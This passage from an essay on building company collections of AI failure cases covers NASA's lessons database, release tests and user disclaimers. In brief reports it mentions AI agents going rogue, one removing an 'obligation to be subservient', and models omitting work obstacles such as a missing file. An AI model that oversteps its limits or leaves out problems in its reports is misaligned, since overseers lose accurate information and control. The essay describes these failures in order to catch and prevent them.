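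About a third of the students didn't find the database easy to use. Nearly two weeks after the class, their submissions were still waiting for review, and many links from other people had been waiting for one to two years. The oldest submissions may have been the hardest to review. Still, a support agent who reports a failure and hears nothing for a year is unlikely to report another, so a company should probably measure how long its curator takes to reply.

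### OpenAI's published cases

A company can also publish some of its own failures. In September 2026, OpenAI released six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its AI agents. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes them as the first reports under a new disclosure framework. In one case, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient".

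In October OpenAI disclosed four more cases involving financial, medical and government data, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. OpenAI had taken months to discover or disclose the two it flagged as "critical".

Judging by these news reports, an entry describes what an agent did and what kind of data was involved, and may include a severity rating. This is first-hand information, which most entries in the AI Incident Database lack. A product team would still have to work out whether its own agent could do the same. A bank's team, for instance, would need to know what the agent in the entry was allowed to do and whether a person had to approve its actions. Some of those details could help an attacker, so they may have to stay in a restricted version of the case.

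*Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's system cards, three from an OpenAI blog post, and two that companies shared anonymously. To find the public ones, its compilers had an AI agent search public documents, and they included the incidents with enough detail. A product company could use the same approach to find cases about the models it rents in very long system cards. It would have to fill in a lot itself, though, because the public accounts often contained so little information that the compilers had trouble grading the incidents.

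### Who may see a case

Some cases need restricted access. Incident reports under the EU's code of practice, for example, go to the authorities, not the public, according to TNW. Inside a company, a sensible default would be to let every employee read reports of ordinary product failures and to restrict cases that contain a method of attack or belong to a legal dispute. Everyone could still see a short version of the restricted cases, with the product situation, the consequence, the response and a person to ask. The shop team could then learn that callers sometimes get a summary to record a false identity check, without seeing the words those callers used.

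Personal details are a poor reason to restrict access to a case, because the curator can remove them when the report comes in. NASA screens its lessons for sensitive information before adding them. Even so, one manager complained that team members from outside NASA had to apply for access one by one, and that this was tedious and discouraged routine use.

### NASA's lessons-learned database

NASA's Lessons Learned Information System is the strongest reason to doubt that a company-wide collection will help. It lets managers look up what earlier projects learned from their successes and mistakes. In 2002 NASA's rules required managers to consult it before major milestones and to submit their own lessons.

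After NASA lost two Mars spacecraft in the late 1990s, Congress asked its audit agency, GAO, whether NASA was learning from its failures. GAO surveyed all of NASA's programme and project managers for its report *NASA* (2002). NASA's inspector general later asked the managers of recent missions about the agency's lessons-learned database for the *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012).

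| | 2002 audit | 2012 review |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | Programme and project managers across NASA | Managers of 28 missions launched from 2005 to 2011 |
| Contributed | 23% in the previous two years | 12 of 28 (43%) |
| Used the database | Not a main source of lessons | 16 of 28 (57%) |
| Found it useful | 53% found lessons useful less than a quarter of the time | 6 of 28 (21%) |

The higher share of contributors in 2012 doesn't show that participation had improved, because the first survey covered two years and the second covered a whole mission, which usually takes much longer. In the 2002 audit, 43% of managers had submitted nothing in two years, and 27% did not know the database existed.

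Managers told GAO that they had trouble finding anything relevant among more than 900 lessons. One official said reviewing them took about two weeks. The managers also had little time. Some feared that reporting a mistake would make them look like bad managers, and one wrote, "People are never rewarded for telling about how they screwed-up."

In 2012 managers called the database outdated, hard to use and irrelevant to their projects. Several considered their own mission unique. One had searched the database and found nothing useful, "but we were able to say that we had checked this box". Only ten of the 28 were familiar with the rule about contributing lessons, which NASA had weakened in 2007 to apply only at the end of a project. Another manager described recording lessons as unfunded work on projects already short of time and money, with teams that break up soon after launch.

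More money didn't clearly produce more lessons. Between 2008 and 2010, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory received $70,000 for lessons-learned work and contributed 35 lessons, or one for every $2,000. The Glenn Research Center received about $470,000 and contributed five, or one for every $94,000. Some of Glenn's money paid for sharing knowledge across the agency, but that probably doesn't explain a gap this large. Both centres fully followed NASA's procedures for lessons, but the Jet Propulsion Laboratory also had an internal process that covered all its projects, which may have mattered more than the budget.

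The NASA Office of Inspector General questioned whether the database was worth about $750,000 a year. NASA's chief engineer thought it was, and pointed to monthly figures on its use. Neither could settle the question, because NASA counted visits and searches but not how often projects applied a lesson. The database would have been a waste if the six satisfied managers had merely read something interesting, but it would have paid for itself many times over if a lesson had kept one of them from losing a spacecraft.

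Managers in the 2002 survey learned lessons mainly from project reviews, briefings and informal talks with colleagues, so low use of the database also doesn't mean that they learned nothing. These sources work well within a team or a centre, but rarely spread lessons between people who don't know each other, such as the phone company's two teams.

An AI company has some advantages over NASA. Its features resemble one another more than a Mars lander resembles a weather satellite, so more of its cases should apply to other features. A failure case also comes with an example and a test that another team can run, while a NASA lesson could be general advice on management. But companies replace AI models so often that cases go out of date faster than lessons about spacecraft. Lack of time and fear of looking incompetent are probably about the same at both.

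### The senior colleague down the corridor

A newer study, *Learning From Software Failures* (2025), suggests that these problems are not specific to NASA or the size of its database. Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues interviewed ten engineers who develop flight software at a national space research centre, and held five more interviews at organisations in other industries, including healthcare and car making.

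All ten engineers had seen the same types of failure recur. Half said nobody wrote down the lessons, and most said writing them down was left to each person. The centre had a wiki with some lessons, but few projects had added any, and most of the engineers hardly knew about it. The most senior engineer described questionnaires that projects should use to learn from failures, but no other participant mentioned them.

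Instead, everyone went to that senior engineer for help. Once, a project manager called in distress because a satellite wouldn't start. The senior engineer recognised the failure and knew that somebody had fixed it three months earlier, but the solution hadn't reached the people who needed it. In response, the centre later set up a modelling group and a test process.

The engineers had little time for writing or searching, and they expected more meetings to be a burden. Some believed coding guidelines and tests were enough to prevent failures from recurring, although one said the organisation's guideline was 150 to 200 pages long and nobody could remember all its rules. People also left often, and one engineer asked how to train a team that changes every six months.

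This was a small study, and two of the ten interviewees were co-authors, though they didn't help analyse the interviews. Interviews elsewhere produced much the same complaints. Together with the NASA audits, the study suggests that the number of entries isn't the main problem. NASA's managers couldn't find the useful lessons among 900, and the engineers didn't look in a wiki that had only a few.

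### Design choices that answer the complaints

Most of the complaints suggest a fairly obvious remedy, and NASA had tried or planned several of these.

| Complaint | Design choice | What happened at NASA |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant cases are hard to find | Labels for the product situation | Some projects sorted the lessons by hand, which one official called laborious and costly |
| Writing takes too long | A short report that somebody else turns into a case | Centres were supposed to have committees for this, but half didn't use them |
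| Reporting a mistake looks bad | Credit when another team uses a case | One centre started rewarding scientists whose knowledge others reused |
| Cases are out of date | Retest dates and an archive | In 2002, nobody reviewed lessons after adding them |
| People don't think to search | Cases that arrive at a design review | A pilot project aimed to deliver lessons when people made critical decisions |

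The audits describe these efforts but don't measure whether they changed any project's decisions, so the audits are better evidence of what people thought was worth trying than of what works.

The whole collection needs a curator with enough time to merge reports, check labels and chase missing information. In 2002 the administrator of NASA's database had several other duties and did little beyond keeping it running. Each case also needs its own owner, and a successor should take over when that person leaves. Naming the owner gives readers someone to ask, which both the space engineers and the designers in the 2023 study preferred to reading a document.

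Retiring cases takes some care. NASA's lessons stayed in the database indefinitely, and a manager who finds three obsolete entries may not read a fourth. But deleting them would be a mistake, because a failure can return when a supplier changes its model, and another team may still use the old one. A simple set of statuses would deal with this:

- "Current" means that the failure occurred in the latest test.
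- "Unconfirmed" means that the owner has missed the retest date or that the model has changed since.
- "Archived" means that the failure rate has stayed below the accepted limit in a sufficiently large retest, or that the company has withdrawn the product.

Software can automatically change a case from current to unconfirmed. Archived cases would disappear from ordinary searches, but their examples would stay in the regression tests. A drop in complaints shouldn't be enough to archive a case.

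Delivering cases at a design review is probably the most promising choice, because it doesn't depend on people remembering to search. Managers at NASA already got many of their lessons from reviews. When the phone company's shop team books its review, it could enter that the input is a spoken conversation, the task is a summary, and staff will place orders based on it. The collection would return the three to five closest cases, which should include the case about the missing refusal.

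NASA had a similar idea. After the 2002 audit, it began an early pilot project to redesign the database so that key information reached project members when they faced a critical decision. The 2012 review gives no result for the pilot, and NASA never finalised the strategic plan that went with it. An earlier redesign had ended after NASA spent about $135,000 on requirements and software design, partly because the office in charge lacked the resources to build it. NASA's experience shows that such a project can easily end before anybody learns whether delivering cases at reviews works.

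The number of cases has to stay small. One NASA manager asked for lessons tailored to particular opportunities instead of notices to everybody, because "too much data inhibits information". If the only question on the form is whether the team has read the cases, a busy team will answer yes whether or not it has read them. Better questions are whether the same failure could happen in the new product and how the team has checked.

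AI models could make this take much less work. Anandayuvaraj and colleagues suggest a chatbot that draws on past failures to advise engineers on their current work. They warn that it would have to fit into the engineers' normal workflow, since the engineers already ignored a wiki and a set of questionnaires. A current model could probably read the shop team's design document and choose relevant cases even if the labels were poor. Before relying on this, the company could give the model design documents from older products and check whether it picks out the failures that later occurred.

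Anandayuvaraj and colleagues point out that there is no established way to measure the value of such practices. Visit counts are easy to collect but don't distinguish a manager who ticked a box from one who changed a design. For every case it delivers, a company could instead record whether the team ran a new test, changed the product or explained why the case didn't apply. The shop team's entry might be "tested 100 conversations, found four missing refusals, added a confirmation step".

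## Using failure cases in design, release checks and messages to users

The shop team added a confirmation step because of the missing refusal, but the same case could lead to several other decisions, each based on a different part of it.

| Decision | Who makes it | What they need from the case | For the call summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop or narrow the feature | Product manager | Rate and consequence | No automatic orders based on a summary |
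| Change the interface | Designer | Example, and when the failure does harm | Play the customer's answer before an order |
| Block a release | The case's owner | Test calls, judging rule and limit | No new model until it passes |
| Prepare support staff | Support manager | Consequence, and how to recognise it | Instructions for "I never ordered this" |
| Warn users | Writer | Conditions | A notice on the order screen |

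Warnings usually take the least work of these, but experiments with them have had mixed results. Changing the product is probably safer when the team can do it, because that also protects customers whose agent is tired or new.

### Whether to keep the feature

In the invented failure case, missing decisions led to about 70 to 230 wrong orders a month. If each one costs the company €60 in postage, refunds and staff time, the total is €4,200 to €13,800. If each of the 20,000 summaries saves an agent one minute, the company saves about 333 hours, or roughly €8,300 at €25 an hour. So the team can't tell whether the feature saves money, even without counting the customers who leave.

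Another option is to keep the feature and have agents confirm each paid order with the customer. Suppose they place 1,500 paid orders a month and each confirmation takes 15 seconds. That adds about six hours of work a month. If confirmation catches nine in ten wrong orders, the rest cost €420 to €1,380, and the summaries are clearly worth having.

The product team should still drop any plan to let software place orders directly from a summary, because no agent would be there to ask the customer.

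### What agents see

The designer needs to know when the failure does harm, which is when an agent is about to place an order. The order screen could have a button that plays the ten seconds of the call that follow the offer, so the agent can check quickly without an explanation of how the model works.

Another idea is to add a separate field called "Customer's decision", which the model fills in with "accepted", "refused" or "unclear". The model could then no longer omit the decision, but it could enter the wrong one. An agent might well trust "accepted" in a separate field more than a summary that doesn't mention the decision, so the new design could lead to more wrong orders even if it produced fewer failures. The team would have to test the field as a new feature, with a new failure case.

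### A test that can stop a release

Besides its regression test, the team needs new random calls and a rule for how many of them may fail. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the team allows at most $c$ failures in $n$ calls, the chance that a version passes is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=0}^{c} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

| Rule | Passes if the true rate is 2% | 10% | 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
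| 20 calls, no failures | 67% | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 20 calls, at most 1 failure | 94% | 39% | 0.2% |
| 100 calls, at most 5 failures | 98% | 6% | under 0.1% |

If the team considers a 2% failure rate acceptable, a rule of no failures in 20 calls would block a version with that rate one time in three, and people would soon get used to overriding it. Allowing one failure in 20 fixes that but lets through many versions that fail on one call in ten. The rule with 100 calls avoids both problems but takes perhaps a day of reading.

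Somebody will eventually want to release a version that has failed a test. The owner could allow this in writing, with a reason and an end date so that the exception doesn't become permanent. People are likely to remove a test that nobody can override the first time it blocks an urgent security fix.

### Obstacles that GPT-6.2 left out

*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests, OpenAI's newest models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI then added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, which substantially reduced these omissions.

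OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for an October update, both have a section called "Blocker Deception", where a blocker is something that gets in the way of the model's work. OpenAI therefore seems to repeat the test from one release to the next, as a regression test. A worse result evidently doesn't have to stop a release, since both models came out. The October card also has a section on performance in cases that users had flagged, which suggests that some user reports become tests too.

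An overall score would have hidden the problem. Mowshowitz reports that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially tests of agentic work. A product manager who saw only that result would have had no reason to look for missing obstacles.

To turn the system card's sentence about obstacles into a failure case, suppose the phone company uses GPT-6.2 Sol to write a weekly report on refunds from 12 files, one for each shop. One file is missing. The model adds up the other 11 and writes a tidy report that doesn't mention the missing file, so the finance manager concludes that refunds have fallen.

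The team could start with OpenAI's remedy. The instructions are part of Codex, so a company with its own product presumably has to write similar ones, such as "List every file you could not open or use." Writing them takes a few minutes, but this still relies on the model to report its own problems. Ordinary software can count the files the model opened and put "11 of 12 shops" at the top of the report, whatever the model writes.

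The count would not catch every obstacle. If a shop uploads last month's file under this month's name, the model still opens 12 files, and only the model can detect the mistake. The team needs the instruction for cases like this, as well as the count for simpler ones.

This failure is unusually easy to test because the team can create the obstacle itself. It can remove a file, run the report and check whether a reader could tell which shop is missing, then repeat the test with an empty file, a locked file and an old one. It should also run the report when nothing is wrong with any of the 12 files, because a model told to mention obstacles may list trivial ones, such as a download that worked on the second attempt. After a month of these, the finance manager would probably stop reading that part of the report.

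The tests should stay in place after the instruction has worked, because somebody may later shorten the prompt to save money and delete the instruction without knowing why it was there.

### What a general disclaimer achieves

Many AI products tell users in small print under the answer that the AI can make mistakes. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025), the best experiment on such disclaimers, compared one with two other ways to make people think harder about a model's advice. The advice came from GPT-4o, then a leading model. Its mistakes are out of date as a guide to current models, but people's reactions to confident advice have probably changed less.

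The 400 participants answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and two questions about how many beans were in a jar. They first gave their own answer, then saw advice that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and answered again. Correct answers earned them a bonus of up to 20% of their pay. Chance decided which of four versions of the advice each participant saw:

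- the plain advice
- the advice with a disclaimer that encouraged them to check it
- the advice with highlighting on the words the model was least certain of
- a version that gave guidance without stating the answer.

Bo and colleagues wanted to know whether participants relied on the advice when it was right and on themselves when it was wrong, which they call "appropriate reliance". For the logic questions, they looked at cases where the participant and the model disagreed. Good and bad advice was harder to define for the jars. One held 856 jellybeans, and advice of 700 would be wrong but would still help someone who had guessed 400. The usual measure of how far people move towards advice is

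$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

Someone who goes from 400 to 550 after advice of 700 has a weight of 0.5.

The three changes could make people follow wrong advice less often, but they also tended to make them follow good advice less often. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions. In some situations, participants also became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice, so an agent's confidence may be a poor guide to which summaries need checking.

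Highlighting had the least effect on reliance and gave people a worse impression of the advice. It would suit the call summaries especially badly because it can only mark words that are there, so it can't show that a customer's refusal is missing. Guidance without an answer made people rely more on themselves in both tasks, but they took significantly longer, which a call centre would notice at once.

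The results may not carry over directly to support agents. Participants worked on each question before seeing the advice, and Bo and colleagues chose this design partly because people who see advice together with the question can rely on it too much. An agent who wasn't on the call has no first answer to compare with the summary, so overreliance could be worse than in the experiment. Each participant also answered only four questions. An agent may see the same disclaimer 50 times a day, and any effect it has at first could disappear within a week.

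### Too much trust and too little

A warning that makes people generally more suspicious takes up their time. Suppose that 20 of 100 call summaries are wrong, and that checking one against the recording takes a minute. A general disclaimer leads agents to check half of the summaries, roughly at random, so they spend 50 minutes and cover about 10 of the wrong ones. A specific warning leads them to check only the 25 calls in which the customer gave a very short answer, which happen to include 18 of the wrong summaries and take 25 minutes to check.

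| Warning | Summaries checked | Wrong ones caught | Wrong ones trusted | Good ones checked for nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| General | 50 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Specific | 25 | 18 | 2 | 7 |

Agents catch more mistakes in half the time with the specific warning, but only because calls with short answers were more likely to have wrong summaries. If just five of the 20 wrong summaries had come from those 25 calls, agents would have done no better than by checking 25 calls at random. They might also have trusted the other 75 summaries more than before, since the warning didn't apply to them. A team should therefore compare the failure rate with and without a condition before including that condition in a warning.

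Whether it is worse to ignore good advice or to trust bad advice depends on the product. In the experiment, people who wrongly ignored the advice gave a wrong answer. At the phone company, agents who distrust a good summary lose a minute, while those who trust a bad one may wrongly charge a customer for a phone. The company should accept a lot of unnecessary checking before orders, but very little before an agent looks up which model the customer owns. Bo and colleagues also advise deciding which kind of error matters more for each task.

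### Teaching people where an AI fails

A more ambitious approach is to teach people, before they start, when to use the AI's answer and when to ignore it. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, built software that finds such rules automatically. One reason to try this is that people with AI help often do no better than the better of the two alone, a pattern that they summarise as a conjecture:

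$$\text{Human} + \text{AI} \leq \max(\text{Human}, \text{AI})$$

In principle this shouldn't happen, since people are free to ignore bad advice, but they have to recognise it first. The main task in the study was to spot traffic lights in noisy photos taken from a car, with an AI model's help. The software worked out the rules in several steps:

1. One round of data collection recorded people's answers without the AI. Another recorded how often they relied on it when nobody had trained them.
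2. The software turned each photo into a vector, as RiskRAG does with model descriptions, so that similar photos lay close together.
3. It searched for groups of similar photos in which people would do better if they changed their habits. A group couldn't be too small or too large, and the same choice had to be right for most of its photos.
4. A language model described each group in words. The software then looked for photos that the description covered wrongly or missed, and the model corrected it.
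5. New participants learned the rules in a training session, which Mozannar and colleagues call onboarding.

The third step contains an idea that any team could use. For a group of cases $N$, the value of a rule is the number of mistakes it prevents:

$$G(N) = \sum_{i \in N} \left[\text{loss}_i(\text{present habit}) - \text{loss}_i(\text{new rule})\right]$$

Suppose that summaries are wrong for 14 of 40 calls about replacement phones, and agents trust them all. A rule to check these calls could prevent 14 mistakes. For 40 calls about identity checks, the summaries are wrong 20 times, but agents already listen to every recording, so the same rule would prevent no mistakes despite the higher failure rate. Training should therefore concentrate on failures that people don't yet expect. The team can identify these with a small pilot, since the failure rate alone doesn't show what people expect.

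In the traffic light task, onboarding raised the accuracy of people working with the AI by 5.2% compared with no onboarding. Everyone in the study saw a card showing how well people and the AI performed, so the gain apparently came from the rules taught in onboarding rather than from these general performance figures.

In the second task, participants answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects, and onboarding had no effect. Showing people a recommendation to use or ignore the AI, without any training, made them do worse. One possible explanation is that a driver can see at a glance that a photo is dark or blurred, while it is harder to recognise what kind of exam question an AI will get wrong. The call summaries could pose the same difficulty, because an agent who reads only the summary can't see that the customer's answer was two words long.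 Software would have to detect short answers and flag the call.

Mozannar and colleagues also considered a third option besides using or ignoring the AI, combining its advice with one's own judgement, but left it for later work. That is unfortunate for support agents, who can't ignore the summary and rely on memory because they never heard the call. They have to either trust the summary or check it.

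People can also write the rules themselves. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested short statements of how an AI performed on particular kinds of cases, with 225 participants across three tasks: detecting fake reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. The descriptions could improve accuracy by helping people notice the AI's failures and by getting them to rely on it more where it was more accurate than they were. The second effect is easy to forget when writing warnings. Agents who know that the summaries nearly always get the phone model right can spend less time checking it and more time checking the orders.

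As Mozannar and colleagues point out, these experiments used simulated AI models and descriptions. The researchers could make sure the descriptions they gave participants were accurate. A description based on 20 calls might be wrong, or might have become outdated when the supplier updated the model in January. The experiments show what people can do with an accurate description, which is the best case for a product team.

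The team should show agents the three bad summaries and also write down what they have in common, because agents may miss the pattern on their own. In an earlier study by some of the traffic light researchers, participants looked at examples and described for themselves where the AI did badly. Only half of them got it right, and those who did performed significantly better on the task.

### Writing a guide as a way to test the model

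Writing training material for users can also lead a team to change the model. *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) is a case study of an AI assistant that helps pathologists grade prostate cancer. While writing the training material, the team came to a different understanding of what pathologists needed from the assistant, and then changed how it developed and assessed the model. The title calls the material a "boundary object" because several professions can use it together although each sees it differently.

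The team wrote the case study itself and did not compare itself with a team that wrote no such material, so the study shows that this can happen but not how often. The mechanism is plausible, though, because a person who has to explain a model to its users soon reaches a question that no test has answered.

The call-summary team could try this with half a page for support agents. The first sentence might be "Summaries sometimes leave out what the customer decided." An agent would then ask which calls this happens on, whether it is worse when there were two offers, and whether to trust a summary that does mention a decision. If the team can't answer the last question, it needs to run a test before writing the rest of the page. This is a good reason to draft the guide when testing starts, while the answers can still affect the product, and to have a support agent read the draft.

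### What to tell agents, support staff and customers

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019), the best-known advice on designing AI products, contains 18 recommendations. The first two are to make clear what a system can do and how well it can do it. The usual disclaimer, "AI can make mistakes", does neither, because it applies equally to a summariser that fails once a year and to one that fails on every third call.

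For the order screen, the team could compare these versions:

| Wording | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." | Stays true after every update | Agents don't know what to check |
| "This summary may leave out a short refusal." | Names the mistake | Agents still have to work out what to do |
| "This summary may leave out a refusal. Ask the customer before you place a paid order." | Names the mistake and the action | Covers only this failure |

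The third is probably the best for this screen because it appears while the agent can still prevent the harm, and it takes only a few seconds to follow. A short general notice can stay elsewhere to cover failures nobody has found yet. The team could also add the failure rate, which at 35% would be "about one summary in three", but writing that down is likely to make them question why the company is shipping the feature.

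A specific warning also has to change when the product does. If it stays on screen for a year after the failure has gone, agents will waste time and learn to ignore the next warning. The simplest solution is to link the warning to the failure case, so that its owner gets a reminder to review the wording whenever the case becomes unconfirmed or is archived.

Support staff who take complaints need different information because the harm has already happened. Their version could be four lines long: if a customer says she never ordered a phone, play the recording from the offer onwards; if she refused, cancel the order and refund her without asking for proof; send the summary to the failure collection; and don't blame the agent who placed the order. Sales staff mainly need to know what not to promise. They can offer business customers a summary of every call, but not a reliable record of what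 callers agreed to.

A text message such as "You ordered a replacement phone for €40. Reply NO to cancel" would let the company's own customers stop a mistaken order before the phone leaves the warehouse. A disclaimer about AI would be of no use to them because they never see the summary. The text works whether the mistake came from the summariser, the speech recogniser or an agent who clicked the wrong button, and the team can send it before anyone has found the cause.
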